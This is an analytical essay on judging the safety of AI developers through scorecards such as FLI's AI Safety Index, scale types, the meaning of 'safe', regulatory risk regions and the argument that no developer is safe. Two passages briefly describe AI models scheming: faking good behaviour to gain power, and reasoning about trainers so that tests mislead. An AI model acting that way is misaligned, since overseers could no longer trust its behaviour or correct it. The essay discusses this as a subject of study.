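# Differences of degree and differences of kind in judging the safety of AI developers and models

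## Degree, kind and the scorecards that grade AI developers

AI developers are the companies that train and release AI models. Several outside groups publish scorecards that rate how safely these companies work, using grades, percentages or ranks, for regulators and customers who cannot inspect the companies directly. One of the most widely reported is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Twice a year, FLI has a panel of outside experts grade the leading developers. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ranked first of nine companies, and no company earned an overall grade above C+.

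| Developer | Overall score | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

The scores follow the American grade-point system, in which an A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0 and an F nothing. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek are Chinese, Mistral is French, and the other five are American or, in Google DeepMind's case, American-owned. (One sentence in FLI's full report gives OpenAI a C+. The score tables there and in the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary give a C, which fits, since 2.28 falls just short of the 2.3 that a C+ is worth.)

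Journalists reported both the low marks in this table and the ranking. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) led with the low marks. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) and the summary of AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) each put both facts into one sentence. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, went further and opened with "The safest AI company in the world, according to independent experts". Krishan meant this bitterly, since the article concerns a reported link between Anthropic's technology and a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran. In November, the Center for AI Safety published *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), a press release for a public statement against the company's safety branding.

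Taken literally, "the safest" and "not safe" can both be true of the same company, just as the tallest of nine children may still be too short for a rollercoaster. Someone who hears one statement as a denial of the other may wrongly conclude either that the ranking is worthless or that the company at the top has passed.

### Degree and kind

Two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it. They differ in kind when they belong to categories that call for different treatment, not just more or less of the same treatment. Beer and whisky differ in degree in their alcohol content, so a sensible host pours less of the whisky. Methanol differs from both in kind, so the host doesn't serve it at all.

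The part about treatment ties the distinction to a purpose. A driver just under the legal alcohol limit and a driver just over it have nearly the same reflexes, so for a doctor they differ slightly in degree. For a police officer they differ in kind, because only the driver under the limit may drive on. Both are right, but it would be a mistake to use the officer's categories to predict the drivers' reaction times.

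*Collapsing* a difference is the error of reporting or treating unequal cases as if they were equal. A smoker does this by saying that cigarettes hardly matter because city air is bad for the lungs too. The argument is somewhat persuasive because city air does harm the lungs. *Inflating* a difference is the error of reporting or treating a small or uncertain gap as a difference of kind. A shopper does this by deciding that a yoghurt with nine grams of sugar is "the healthy one" because another has ten, and may then eat three of them for that reason.

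One mistake in judging AI developers is to ignore differences of degree and say "they are all unsafe, so it makes no difference whose model we buy". Another is to treat a difference of degree as a difference of kind and call one developer "the safe one", because people who believe this stop checking whether it is safe.

The risk assessment chapter of FLI's report, which covers how companies test their models for dangerous abilities, could be used to support both collapsing and inflating the differences between developers. It describes "clear tiers", with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the lead, Meta a step behind, and the remaining companies offering little of substance to assess. It also warns of "safety-washing", in which companies sell their products as safer than the alternatives although, for the largest risks, the differences are marginal. These claims are compatible because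 the tiers describe testing procedures, while the warning is about the risk that remains after testing. But a reader who overlooks the words "for the largest risks" could conclude that the companies barely differ at all, and one who remembers only the tiers could conclude that the leaders' products are much safer. The word "safer" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies in what respect.

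A scale can also shrink a difference of kind to a single step. FLI found that five of the nine companies have published a safety framework, a document that sets out how the company will identify and limit severe risks from its models. For a regulator who wants to hold a company to its word, this is a difference of kind, because the other four have no text to enforce. Yet in the domain on safety frameworks, the panel gave a D to xAI, which has one, and a D- to Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which do not. The panel judged the thresholds in xAI's framework "effectively non-binding", as nobody has defined authority to act on them, and gave the two Chinese companies some credit for signing general commitments and having dedicated safety teams. These may well be fair grades for overall effort, but a reader who sees only the letters can't tell which companies have a framework.

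### What a grade lets one say

What readers can infer from a grade depends on the type of scale behind it. The standard account comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose 1946 article in *Science*, "On the Theory of Scales of Measurement", sorted scales into four types by how far one could change the numbers without losing information.

On a *nominal* scale, numbers or labels only name things, like the numbers on football shirts. A club could swap the numbers without losing any information, as long as no two players shared one. A nominal scale can show whether two things belong to the same group and how many things are in each group. Whether a developer has published a safety framework is a nominal measure.

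An *ordinal* scale adds order. Geologists rank minerals by which scratches which, and any other numbers that kept the same ranking would work as well. The numbers show which of two minerals is harder, but not by how much.

An *interval* scale has equal steps and an arbitrary zero. The difference between 10 and 20 degrees Celsius equals the difference between 20 and 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10, because the ratio changes with the scale. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 50 and 68.

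It makes sense to say "twice as much" only on a *ratio* scale, which has a true zero, as lengths and counts do. If one model fails 4 tests in a set of 100 and another fails 2, the first failed twice as often on that set. This does not mean the second is twice as safe, because safety in general has no such count.

Letter grades are ordinal. A B is better than a C, but the grades don't measure how much better. FLI's decimal scores make this easy to forget. Anthropic's 2.66 is almost exactly double Meta's 1.32, but that doesn't mean Anthropic is twice as safe, because the ratio depends on which grade is worth zero points. If FLI had made an F worth one point and raised every other letter by one as well, the same grades would have produced scores of 3.66 and 2.32, a ratio of about 1.6.

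Averages have a related weakness, because they depend on the spacing between letters. In the grade-point system, most neighbouring letters are 0.3 or 0.4 apart, but a D- is worth 0.7 and an F is worth 0. A hypothetical developer with a C+ and an F averages (2.3 + 0) / 2 = 1.15, while a second with a C- and a D- averages (1.7 + 0.7) / 2 = 1.20, so the second is ahead. If the letters are evenly spaced instead, with F worth 0, D- worth 1, D worth 2, and so on up to C- at 4 and C+ at 6, the first developer averages 3.0 and the second 2.5, so the first is ahead even though no grade has changed.

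Stevens acknowledged that, strictly, nobody should take means of ordinal data, but he allowed that the practice often leads to useful results. The same seems true of the scorecards. When one developer gets better grades than another in every domain, as Anthropic does against Meta, no renumbering of the grades can reverse the order of their averages, so the average is a harmless summary. But if each developer does better in some domains, the order of their averages may depend on the number assigned by convention to an F.

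### Developers and models

Evaluators judge a developer by its conduct, which includes what it has promised, who inside the company can stop a release, what it discloses, and how it treats employees who raise an alarm. They learn about this largely by reading documents. A model is a piece of software, and they judge it largely by running tests of what it can do, how it behaves when someone asks for help with something dangerous, and how well its safeguards hold up under attack.

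Five of the six domains in FLI's index deal chiefly with the developer. The sixth, called Current Harms, covers both model results on four groups of safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and company matters such as user privacy, incident handling and military work. eWeek rightly warned that the scores do not certify how safely any individual model performs.

The two judgments can differ. Meta scores well above Alibaba Cloud overall, at 1.32 against 0.87, but in Current Harms Alibaba Cloud gets a C- and Meta a D-. Reviewers found Alibaba's benchmark results stronger than they had expected, although the company has not published a safety framework. The reversal is only partly about models, since one reviewer also faulted Meta over a $375 million jury finding on children's safety. Still, a customer choosing a model and an official choosing which company to inspect would do well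 to look at different rows of FLI's table.

Other projects test the models directly. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes one that appeared in December 2026. Its tests showed large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, carrying out tasks on their own, and open-weight models did worst.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters the developer publishes so that anyone can run and alter them, make it harder to say whom a safety grade applies to. Mistral, which came last in FLI's table, told Axios that the index penalises open-source work like its own, because its business customers decide how to fine-tune the models (train them further) and which safety controls to build in. This objection has some merit, since the safety of the final system depends partly on people whom FLI does not grade. But openness does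 not explain the rest of Mistral's result. The company has published no safety framework and did not answer FLI's survey, and it could have done both while releasing every model it makes.

### Who runs the scorecards, and how

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its first index in November 2024. The Summer 2026 edition is the fourth, and was still the latest in early December 2026. FLI's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future systems), governance and accountability, and information sharing. For this edition they used company documents, research papers, benchmark results and investigative journalism up to 3 June 2026. They also sent out a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

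Seven outside reviewers then gave each company a letter grade for each domain within their expertise. FLI's grading scales set absolute standards, so all nine companies could in principle have received an A, but each reviewer decided how to weigh the indicators within a domain. FLI averaged the reviewers' grades into a domain score and the six domain scores into an overall score. It keeps the individual grades confidential, which is a real loss because outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers behind a C agreed or were split between Bs and Ds.

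FLI concedes that it cannot verify what companies report about themselves and that it struggles to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. Axios adds that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several panel members share its worries. Such leanings could well lower all the grades, but they give less reason to doubt how the companies rank against each other.

SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France whose ratings Semafor reported in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), grades only the text of the published safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They applied 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power to the frameworks of twelve companies. Two researchers divided the criteria between them for a first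 round of scoring, and two more checked every score for consistency. Each criterion gets a percentage, from 0% for a practice the framework never mentions to 100% for the highest possible standard. Weighted averages produce a score for each of four dimensions (identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance), and the four count equally. Unlike FLI, SaferAI publishes its reasoning for all 780 pairs of company and criterion.

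Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33%, and G42 of Abu Dhabi third with 24%. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 51%, which SaferAI calls the peer ceiling.

Because SaferAI takes the documents at face value, a company can earn points for promises it does not keep. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, whose framework commits it to sharing evaluation results, but which released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The percentages also cover the policy Anthropic had before it issued a new version in February 2026, and according to FLI, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

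AI Lab Watch is the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, who launched it in April 2024 as an unfunded project with no ties to any organisation (Stein-Perlman, 2024, *Introducing AI Lab Watch*) and later rebuilt it from scratch. He collects public information on what companies do about extreme risks and scores it against a list of desirable actions. He weights the actions, and the seven categories that contain them, by their importance for safety and by how much the evidence reveals. On the home page of AI Lab Watch (2025) as it stood that July, Anthropic scored 44% for risk assessment, which had a weight of 27% and so added about 12 points to its total. It scored 3% for preventing scheming, in which a model fakes good behaviour in order to gain power. That category had a weight of 21%, so it added less than one point. Anthropic's total was 27%, ahead of Google DeepMind at 21% and OpenAI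 at 17%, with Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek all at 5% or below. FLI dates the site's last update to 15 September 2025, so the scores don't reflect later changes.

The home page of Stein-Perlman's scorecard calls the scores and weights "largely judgment calls". In the discussion under *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the post that announced the rebuilt site, readers asked why it used so many numbers. The reply was that the numbers carry a lot of real information that a more cautious format would lose. One reader still wanted to know what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. For this scorecard, the safest answer is ordinal. A score of 37% in some category means that Stein-Perlman thought the company was doing better there than one with 28% and worse than one with 56%.

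## What "safe" and "unsafe" mean when risk is never zero

Whether a company is safe depends on how much risk the word "safe" allows, as well as on the company's score on a scorecard. If the word allows no risk, every AI developer is unsafe, and so are kettles, staircases and peanuts. Saying "everyone is unsafe" is then true but uninformative, because it would be true whatever the developers had done.

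The same sentence can be informative if the speaker uses a more modest standard. When an inspector checks nine restaurants against the hygiene rules and reports that all nine are unsafe, diners have a good reason to eat at home, because some of the nine could have passed. But the report doesn't show them which kitchen is the worst.

### How "safe" differs from "tall" and "dangerous"

Linguists sort adjectives by what determines whether the plain word applies. Whether a *relative* adjective, such as "tall" or "expensive", applies to something depends on what it is compared with. *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates* (Kennedy and McNally, 2005) gives the example of the Mars Pathfinder mission, which was cheap for a space mission but expensive compared with other things called Pathfinder, such as mountain bikes and cars.

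Other adjectives depend on the end of a scale. In *Total Adjectives vs. Partial Adjectives* (2004), the linguists Rotstein and Winter studied pairs such as clean and dirty, healthy and sick, and safe and dangerous. The first word in each pair is a *total* adjective, which describes the absence of something, such as dirt, and applies only at or near the end of the scale. The second is a *partial* adjective, which describes the presence of that thing and, as a first approximation, applies if there is any of it at all.

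Safety has a maximum that can be reached, at least in principle, while a dangerous thing could always be worse. This difference affects which words go together. Kennedy and McNally note that a treatment can be "completely safe" but hardly "completely dangerous". Similarly, a glass can be almost clean, but "almost dirty" sounds odd.

For Rotstein and Winter, where that end lies depends on the context. A dress is clean if it has no visible spots, but a nurse calls a bandage clean only if it is sterile. In the same way, a thing is safe if it is no more dangerous than whatever counts as zero danger in the context. On Kennedy and McNally's stricter account, words like "dry" and "straight" normally require the actual end of the scale.

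This affects what a comparison implies. According to Kennedy and McNally, if the floor is drier than the countertop, the countertop is not dry. If "safe" works the same way, calling one developer safer than another implies that the other is not safe. Rotstein and Winter, however, allow two towels to both be clean even if one is cleaner. Their view seems closer to how people talk about safety, because "both airlines are safe, but one is slightly safer" is not a contradiction.

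We can call one dirty dress cleaner than another. But Rotstein and Winter observe that "the red shirt is dirtier than the blue shirt", said without prior context, suggests that both shirts are dirty. If the pattern holds for safety, "Anthropic is safer than Meta" and "Meta is more dangerous than Anthropic" rank the companies the same way, but only the second suggests that both are dangerous. A journalist who chooses the second wording just to rank the companies may suggest this without noticing.

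The first approximation also oversimplifies where danger begins. We can consistently say "it isn't dangerous, but there is a small risk", whereas "the door isn't open, but it is ajar" is a contradiction, because a door is open as soon as it is ajar. Rotstein and Winter therefore let the threshold for "dangerous" lie anywhere on the scale. They describe a bumpy road that is "certainly not safe" but only almost dangerous, because a careful driver could cope with it.

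"Unsafe" can mean merely "not safe", as a bumpy road might be, but many listeners will hear "dangerous". A speaker can therefore alarm an audience by saying "every AI developer is unsafe" and, when someone objects, retreat to the claim that no developer is free of risk.

### Whether anything is strictly safe

The philosopher Peter Unger argued in 1975 that words like "flat" and "empty" are almost never strictly true of anything. A theatre with one person in it is not strictly empty, and a road that looks flat has bumps under a microscope. Unger's larger aim was to question how much people know. He argued that "certain" is a word of the same type, so if knowing something requires being certain of it, people know almost nothing. By the same reasoning, almost nothing is strictly safe, because almost everything carries some risk.

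Kennedy and McNally point out that one can accept Unger's strict meanings and still explain why people use these words so successfully. They draw on the linguist Peter Lasersohn, who proposed that every expression has a "pragmatic halo" of meanings close enough to the strict one that people in the conversation can ignore the difference. The size of the halo depends on the context. People may call a huge cinema empty when it has a handful of people in it, but they wouldn't say the same of a small room with that many people.

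Kennedy and McNally also give an example in which one drinker offers to replace another's empty glass, and the other replies that it still has a few drops in it. The reply works as a joke because it is strictly correct but misses the point. "No AI developer is really safe" can miss the point in the same way when someone has asked which developer handles a particular risk better. But it is a serious objection if the remaining risk is not negligible, and then the speaker should say roughly how large that risk is.

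Lasersohn's account makes most everyday uses of "safe" strictly false but close enough to the truth, while Rotstein and Winter's makes them true. The difference matters little to someone judging a developer, because both accounts leave open how much risk one can ignore in a given context. A nurse knows what "clean" means for a bandage because hospitals have settled it, but nobody has settled what "safe" means for an AI developer. A shop that wants help with its emails can ignore risks that a health ministry worried about engineered viruses must consider. When a writer calls a developer safe without giving a purpose and a level of risk, each reader will fill in their own.

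### The sorites paradox

Once "safe" allows a little risk, its boundary becomes blurred, and an ancient Greek puzzle applies to it. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never turns something that is not a heap into one. It seems to follow that no amount of sand is a heap. Philosophers call this the *sorites paradox*, from the Greek word for a heap. A version for AI developers goes like this:

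1. A developer that takes no precautions is unsafe.
2. No single small improvement, such as one more test before a release, turns an unsafe developer into a safe one.
3. Therefore no number of small improvements will ever make a developer safe.

The second premise relies on what van Rooij, in *Vagueness and linguistics*, calls tolerance, the idea that small changes in a thing don't affect whether a vague word applies to it. But the argument also works in reverse. A developer that takes every conceivable precaution is safe, and dropping one precaution never makes a safe developer unsafe, so a developer that takes no precautions is safe too. The same reasoning leads to opposite conclusions, so it supports neither.

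Small steps can still add up to a large difference. If each improvement cuts a developer's yearly risk of causing a disaster by 1%, hardly anyone would notice a single improvement, but 917 in a row would bring a risk of one in a hundred down to just under one in a million.

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the second premise. Timothy Williamson holds that vague words have sharp boundaries, so one of the 917 steps makes the developer safe, but nobody can know which. Others think that truth comes in degrees, and that each step makes "this developer is safe" slightly truer. On both views, the developer at one in a hundred and the developer at one in a million remain clearly different.

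A blurred boundary leaves some freedom to whoever has to draw a line. A town could set the speed limit outside a school at 19 or 21 miles per hour instead of 20, and nobody could prove it wrong, but it couldn't defend a limit of 90. Defining "safe" as zero risk would avoid the paradox by making the boundary sharp, but every developer would then count as unsafe.

### "Safe" is not "risk-free": the benzene case

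In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide how much risk a workplace could have and still count as safe. The case concerned benzene, a chemical in petrol and solvents that causes leukaemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, had cut the limit for benzene in the air from 10 parts per million to 1. It relied on its general policy for substances that cause cancer, which was to presume that no level is safe unless someone clearly proves otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage. OSHA had not found that exposure at 10 parts per million had ever caused leukaemia.

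The Court struck down the new limit by five votes to four. The five did not agree on their reasons, so the main opinion, by Justice John Paul Stevens, is only a plurality opinion. Stevens wrote that "safe" does not mean "risk-free". Driving a car and breathing city air carry some risk, but few people would call them unsafe. In his view, a workplace is unsafe only if it exposes workers to a significant risk of harm, and OSHA had to find such a risk before setting a stricter limit. Three other justices joined this part of the opinion.

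Stevens dealt with the blurred boundary by starting from clear cases: "Some risks are plainly acceptable, and others are plainly unacceptable." Only two other justices joined this passage. If the odds are one in a billion that a drink of chlorinated water will cause a fatal cancer, he reasoned, the risk is not significant. If the odds are one in a thousand that regularly inhaling petrol vapour containing benzene will be fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and act on it. Stevens left the agency to decide where a risk becomes significant between these odds, which differ by a factor of a million, and did not require it to calculate exact probabilities.

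OSHA might have been able to make that argument. According to industry testimony, exposures at the time would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. That is a risk of up to 1 in 90,000 per worker each year, or about 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career. The career risk is not far from Stevens's example of a significant risk. But OSHA refused to rely on the estimate and added that it had to choose the most protective level anyway, because no level was safe.

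The agency did not apply this principle consistently either. It did not require medical examinations for workers exposed to less than 0.5 parts per million, although on its own theory they were still at risk. Stevens took this to mean that OSHA, too, accepted that some risks are too small to regulate. People who say that no level is safe still have to stop regulating at some level, and their claim gives them no reason to choose one level over another.

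OSHA objected that if it had to prove a significant risk, it would have to wait for people to die. Stevens replied that the agency could use cautious assumptions and did not need anything close to scientific certainty, only to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. Even this test could be hard to apply to AI developers. OSHA had studies of real deaths, including one that found seven more leukaemia deaths than expected among about 600 workers with higher exposures. Nobody has a comparable count for the disasters that people fear from advanced AI, and a lack of deaths so far would not prove that the risk is small.

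### Three regions of risk

A single line between safe and unsafe gives a company little reason to improve once it is on the safe side. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, uses two lines, which divide risks into three regions. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) is the classic account of this approach.

| Region | One person's yearly risk of death | What follows |
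|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity must change or stop, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | The company must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable and keep reviewing it |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | HSE usually asks for nothing more, unless a further reduction is reasonably practicable |

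The regions differ in kind because each calls for different treatment. Within the middle, tolerable region, the duty varies by degree. In 1999–2000, the yearly risk of death at work was 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 388,565 in services. Both risks are in the tolerable region, although the risk in construction was about eighteen times that in services.

Whether a safety measure is "reasonably practicable" depends on how much risk it removes and what it costs. In 2001, HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million. Suppose a firm has 1,000 workers, each with a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per year. Halving that risk would prevent 0.05 deaths a year on average, which is worth £50,000. If the risk were 1 in 500,000 to begin with, halving it would be worth only £1,000 a year. Under British law, a firm may refuse a measure only if the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit,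 so it may have to spend more than these amounts. The duty is the same at both levels of risk, but a firm with the higher risk has to spend far more to meet it.

The benzene risk of up to 1 in 90,000 would also have been in the middle region. A British regulator would have needed to decide only whether the cost of reducing the risk was out of proportion to the lives saved, not whether the risk made a workplace "unsafe".

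HSE calls its figures guidelines, not rigid benchmarks, but some users have treated them as rigid. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by the safety engineers Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, objects to how such targets are conceived and used. An average can also hide a much higher risk to some people. In the late 1990s, the yearly risk of death from domestic and other gas use was about 1 in 1.5 million, low enough to count as broadly acceptable. HSE took action anyway, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants at much greater risk.

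Regulators still use the three regions. In June 2025 HSE said it was moving the framework to new web pages and did not intend to change its principles. The tolerability of risk is also central to the decisions of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), according to ONR's *Risk informed regulatory decision making*. HSE first developed the approach for nuclear power stations, and when other industries adopted it, HSE noted that their limits could differ. Anyone who applies it to AI would likewise do better to use the three regions without copying the numerical limits. AI companies already do something similar when they set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

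### Two developers above the limit

Alder and Birch are two imaginary AI developers. Each year, Alder has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills at least fifty people, and Birch has a 1 in 100 chance. The regulator sets the limit at 1 in 5,000 a year, the figure HSE proposed in 2001 for accidents of that size at major industrial sites. Nobody can estimate such odds precisely for real AI developers, but made-up numbers make it easier to see which statements are true.

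| Statement | True? | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| "Both are unsafe." | Yes | A regulator deciding whether either may carry on as it is |
| "Alder is safer than Birch." | Yes | A customer who will buy from one of them anyway |
| "Alder is the safe one." | No | Alder's marketing department |
| "They are as bad as each other." | No | Birch's marketing department |
| "Birch is ten times as risky as Alder." | Yes | An inspector deciding where to spend time |
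| "Alder must cut its risk to a fifth, and Birch to a fiftieth." | Yes | The two companies, and anyone checking their progress |

"Ten times as risky" makes sense here because a probability has a true zero, unlike the scorecards' grades. The ratio matters to the inspector because a modest improvement at Birch can reduce risk more than a large one at Alder. Cutting Birch's risk by a tenth lowers the yearly chance of disaster by 1 in 1,000, while cutting Alder's in half lowers it by only 1 in 2,000. Neither improvement would bring a company under the limit, so a regulator who recorded only "safe" or "unsafe" would see no progress.

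Telling a customer who needs one of the two products that both companies are unsafe does not help them choose. A member of parliament deciding whether to restrict both companies learns little from hearing that Alder is safer. The fact that both companies are unsafe is not enough to show that differences above the limit do not matter. If the regulator shut down Birch and left Alder alone, the combined risk would fall by about nine-tenths, but the remaining risk would still be five times the limit.

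## The argument that no developer is safe and the differences do not matter

Alder and Birch were both over the regulator's limit, and it was still useful to know which was worse. Some opponents of advanced AI think that this no longer holds for the real developers, because all of them are so far over any sensible limit. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A company that builds AI capable of causing human extinction must meet an *adequacy standard*, a level of safety good enough to justify going ahead.
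2. No developer meets it.
3. Below the standard, differences between developers change neither the outcome nor the moral verdict.
4. Therefore people should judge all developers alike.

Few people spell out the whole argument. Many accept the first two premises, but the step from "none of them is good enough" to "they are all the same" requires premise 3.

### How safe is safe enough

The argument is mainly about *superintelligence*, AI that is much smarter than people at essentially every mental task. People have not agreed on how safe a company would have to be before building it, but several have proposed answers.

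Before the first nuclear test, Trinity, in 1945, some physicists worried that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and end all life on Earth. Their calculations showed beyond reasonable doubt that it would not. William Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, can imagine accepting the test on evidence that strong, but thinks that even a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom would probably have been too high. That standard is reasonable, because with about eight billion people alive, a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone amounts to eight million deaths on average.

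Others set a standard without giving a number. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, a commentary on a 2025 public statement, asks for a very low risk: "Not zero, but far lower than it is now". The statement itself calls for a ban until scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Senator Bernie Sanders quoted this demand in a March 2026 bill, the *AI Data Center Moratorium*.

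None of these standards requires zero risk, so they avoid OSHA's mistake in the benzene case. Saunders's standard depends on how large the risk is, while the 2025 statement's depends on whether scientists and the public are convinced. A developer that posed a tiny risk would still fail the statement's test if it could not persuade them of that.

### Why critics say that nobody meets the standard

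Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, they write that the more cautious companies "are still reckless". They accuse Anthropic of altering its voluntary commitments at the last minute when it cannot meet them, and they call its plans vague. They think Anthropic looks good only because observers are "grading on a curve" by comparing it with other developers.

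Their best evidence is an estimate they attribute to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who puts the chance that AI causes a catastrophe for civilisation at 10–25%. That is 100 to 250 times the 1 in 1,000 risk that Saunders considers too high. The estimate covers AI as a whole, but even at the lower end, Anthropic's share would be below 1 in 1,000 only if it accounted for less than a hundredth of the total risk.

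Mikhail Samin, who campaigns against the race to build advanced AI, makes a more technical argument in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a page of short posts on the forum LessWrong. He writes that nobody at Anthropic can point to a credible plan for controlling a model that is smarter than people in general. Such a model could reason about its trainers, so good behaviour in earlier tests would prove little, and the developer would have to pass the hardest test on the first try.

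In *Anthropic delenda est*, the pause campaigner Holly Elmore argues that most of Anthropic's closed-door lobbying is the same as other AI companies'. Outsiders can't easily check this. Even if it is true, companies that lobby alike may still test their models very differently.

Premise 2 looks strong for superintelligence, and the failing grades FLI's panel gave for existential safety support it. It is weaker as a judgment of everything the companies do now. One commenter under Samin's post objected that grave future risks, even ones nobody knows how to avert, do not immediately make it repugnant to release today's best models. Knowing whether a company could control a superintelligence would also do very little to help a hospital judge how well its current model protects patients' records.

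### Whether it matters who builds it

One defence of premise 3 is that the outcome would be the same whichever developer built superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *March to Stop Superintelligence*, say that everyone will die if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds one with anything like current techniques and understanding. If they are right, a developer's extra care would not prevent those deaths. The campaign group ControlAI likewise wants to stop anyone, anywhere, from creating superintelligent AI.

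*The IABIED statement is not literally true* objects that someone could conceivably build a superintelligence without killing everyone. One reader replied that if a major nuclear power launched most of its missiles, more than a billion people would die, and it would be pedantic to answer that the missiles might all land in the ocean. The reply is fair, but it turns a claim about what must happen into a claim about what is likely, so the argument now depends on how likely the outcome is.

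In another comment under Samin's post, someone asks whether there is any difference between being killed by OpenAI's AI and being killed by Anthropic's. There is no difference for the people killed, but if one developer's AI is more likely to kill people, that matters beforehand, just as it matters to people choosing a flight if one airline crashes more often.

The effect of one developer's extra care depends on how high the risks are. Suppose three developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe (these numbers are invented). The total risk, meaning the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe, is 1 minus the chance that all three avoid it. That is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 27.1%. If one developer halves its risk to 5%, the total falls to 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 23.1%.

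| Risk from each developer | Total risk | Total if one developer halves its risk | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.97% | 2.48% | 0.49 |
| 10% | 27.10% | 23.05% | 4.05 |
| 25% | 57.81% | 50.78% | 7.03 |
| 50% | 87.50% | 81.25% | 6.25 |
| 95% | 99.99% | 99.87% | 0.12 |

One developer's improvement raises humanity's chance of survival most in the middle of the table, including at 50% each, where a catastrophe is already very likely. At 95% each, it helps little because the other two developers will almost certainly cause a catastrophe anyway. The chance of survival rises from 1 in 8,000 to about 1 in 760, which is ten times better but still very low. Anyone who believes the bottom row should put nearly all their effort into stopping all three developers. Even so, 0.12 percentage points of eight billion people is more than nine million lives on average, so the difference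 still matters, though far less than a ban would.

A risk can therefore be much too high to accept and still be far below the level at which differences between developers stop mattering. If Amodei's upper figure of 25% were the total for three equally risky developers, each would have a risk of about 9%, close to the second row.

People on both sides sometimes confuse the two claims. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that it is hard to rule out a double-digit chance that the race to superintelligence leads to ruin. The philosopher William MacAskill answered that the book does not argue for a 10% chance of ruin. He granted that someone could believe in a 10% risk and still think only a global moratorium would reduce it, but he knew of nobody who did. A 10% risk would be more than enough to support premise 2 but, at least if the risks are independent, far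 too low for the outcome defence of premise 3.

### When the risks are linked or unequal

The table assumes that the developers' failures are independent. But the leading developers use similar methods, so they may fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10% chance that these methods fail for everyone, and otherwise they work for everyone. The total risk is then 10%, not 27.1%. If one developer finds a way to avoid failure in half of the cases where the methods fail, the total stays at 10%, because the other two still fail in all of them. The differences between developers can therefore be irrelevant even when the risk is low.

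Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that Yudkowsky and Soares are right and every developer will fail. If they are wrong, each developer has an independent 10% risk. The total risk is then about 63.6%, and halving one developer's 10% lowers it to about 61.5%. This reduction is half as large as the one in the table's second row. A person who is undecided about the book's argument should therefore still care about the differences between developers, but less than someone who rejects the argument.

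The table also assumes that every developer gets a chance to cause a catastrophe. Suppose instead that only the first company to build a superintelligence matters, because its system determines what happens next. The leading company has a 60% chance of being first, and the other two have 30% and 10%. If each company would have a 95% chance of causing a catastrophe if it came first, the total risk is 95%. Halving the leader's risk lowers the total to 66.5%, but halving the risk of the company with a 10% chance of being first lowers it only to about 90%. The leader's safety therefore matters a great deal, even though the risks are as high as in the bottom row of the table.

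A commenter under Samin's post similarly supposed that someone at Anthropic puts the chance of doom at 15% if Anthropic builds the technology and 30% if another company does. Another commenter replied that these figures leave out whether the other companies would then stop. That can determine whether Anthropic's entry lowers or raises the total risk. Suppose Anthropic joins a race against a single rival with a 30% risk and has an even chance of winning. If the winner ends the race, the total risk falls from 30% to 22.5%. If both companies build the technology anyway and their risks are independent, it rises to 40.5%.

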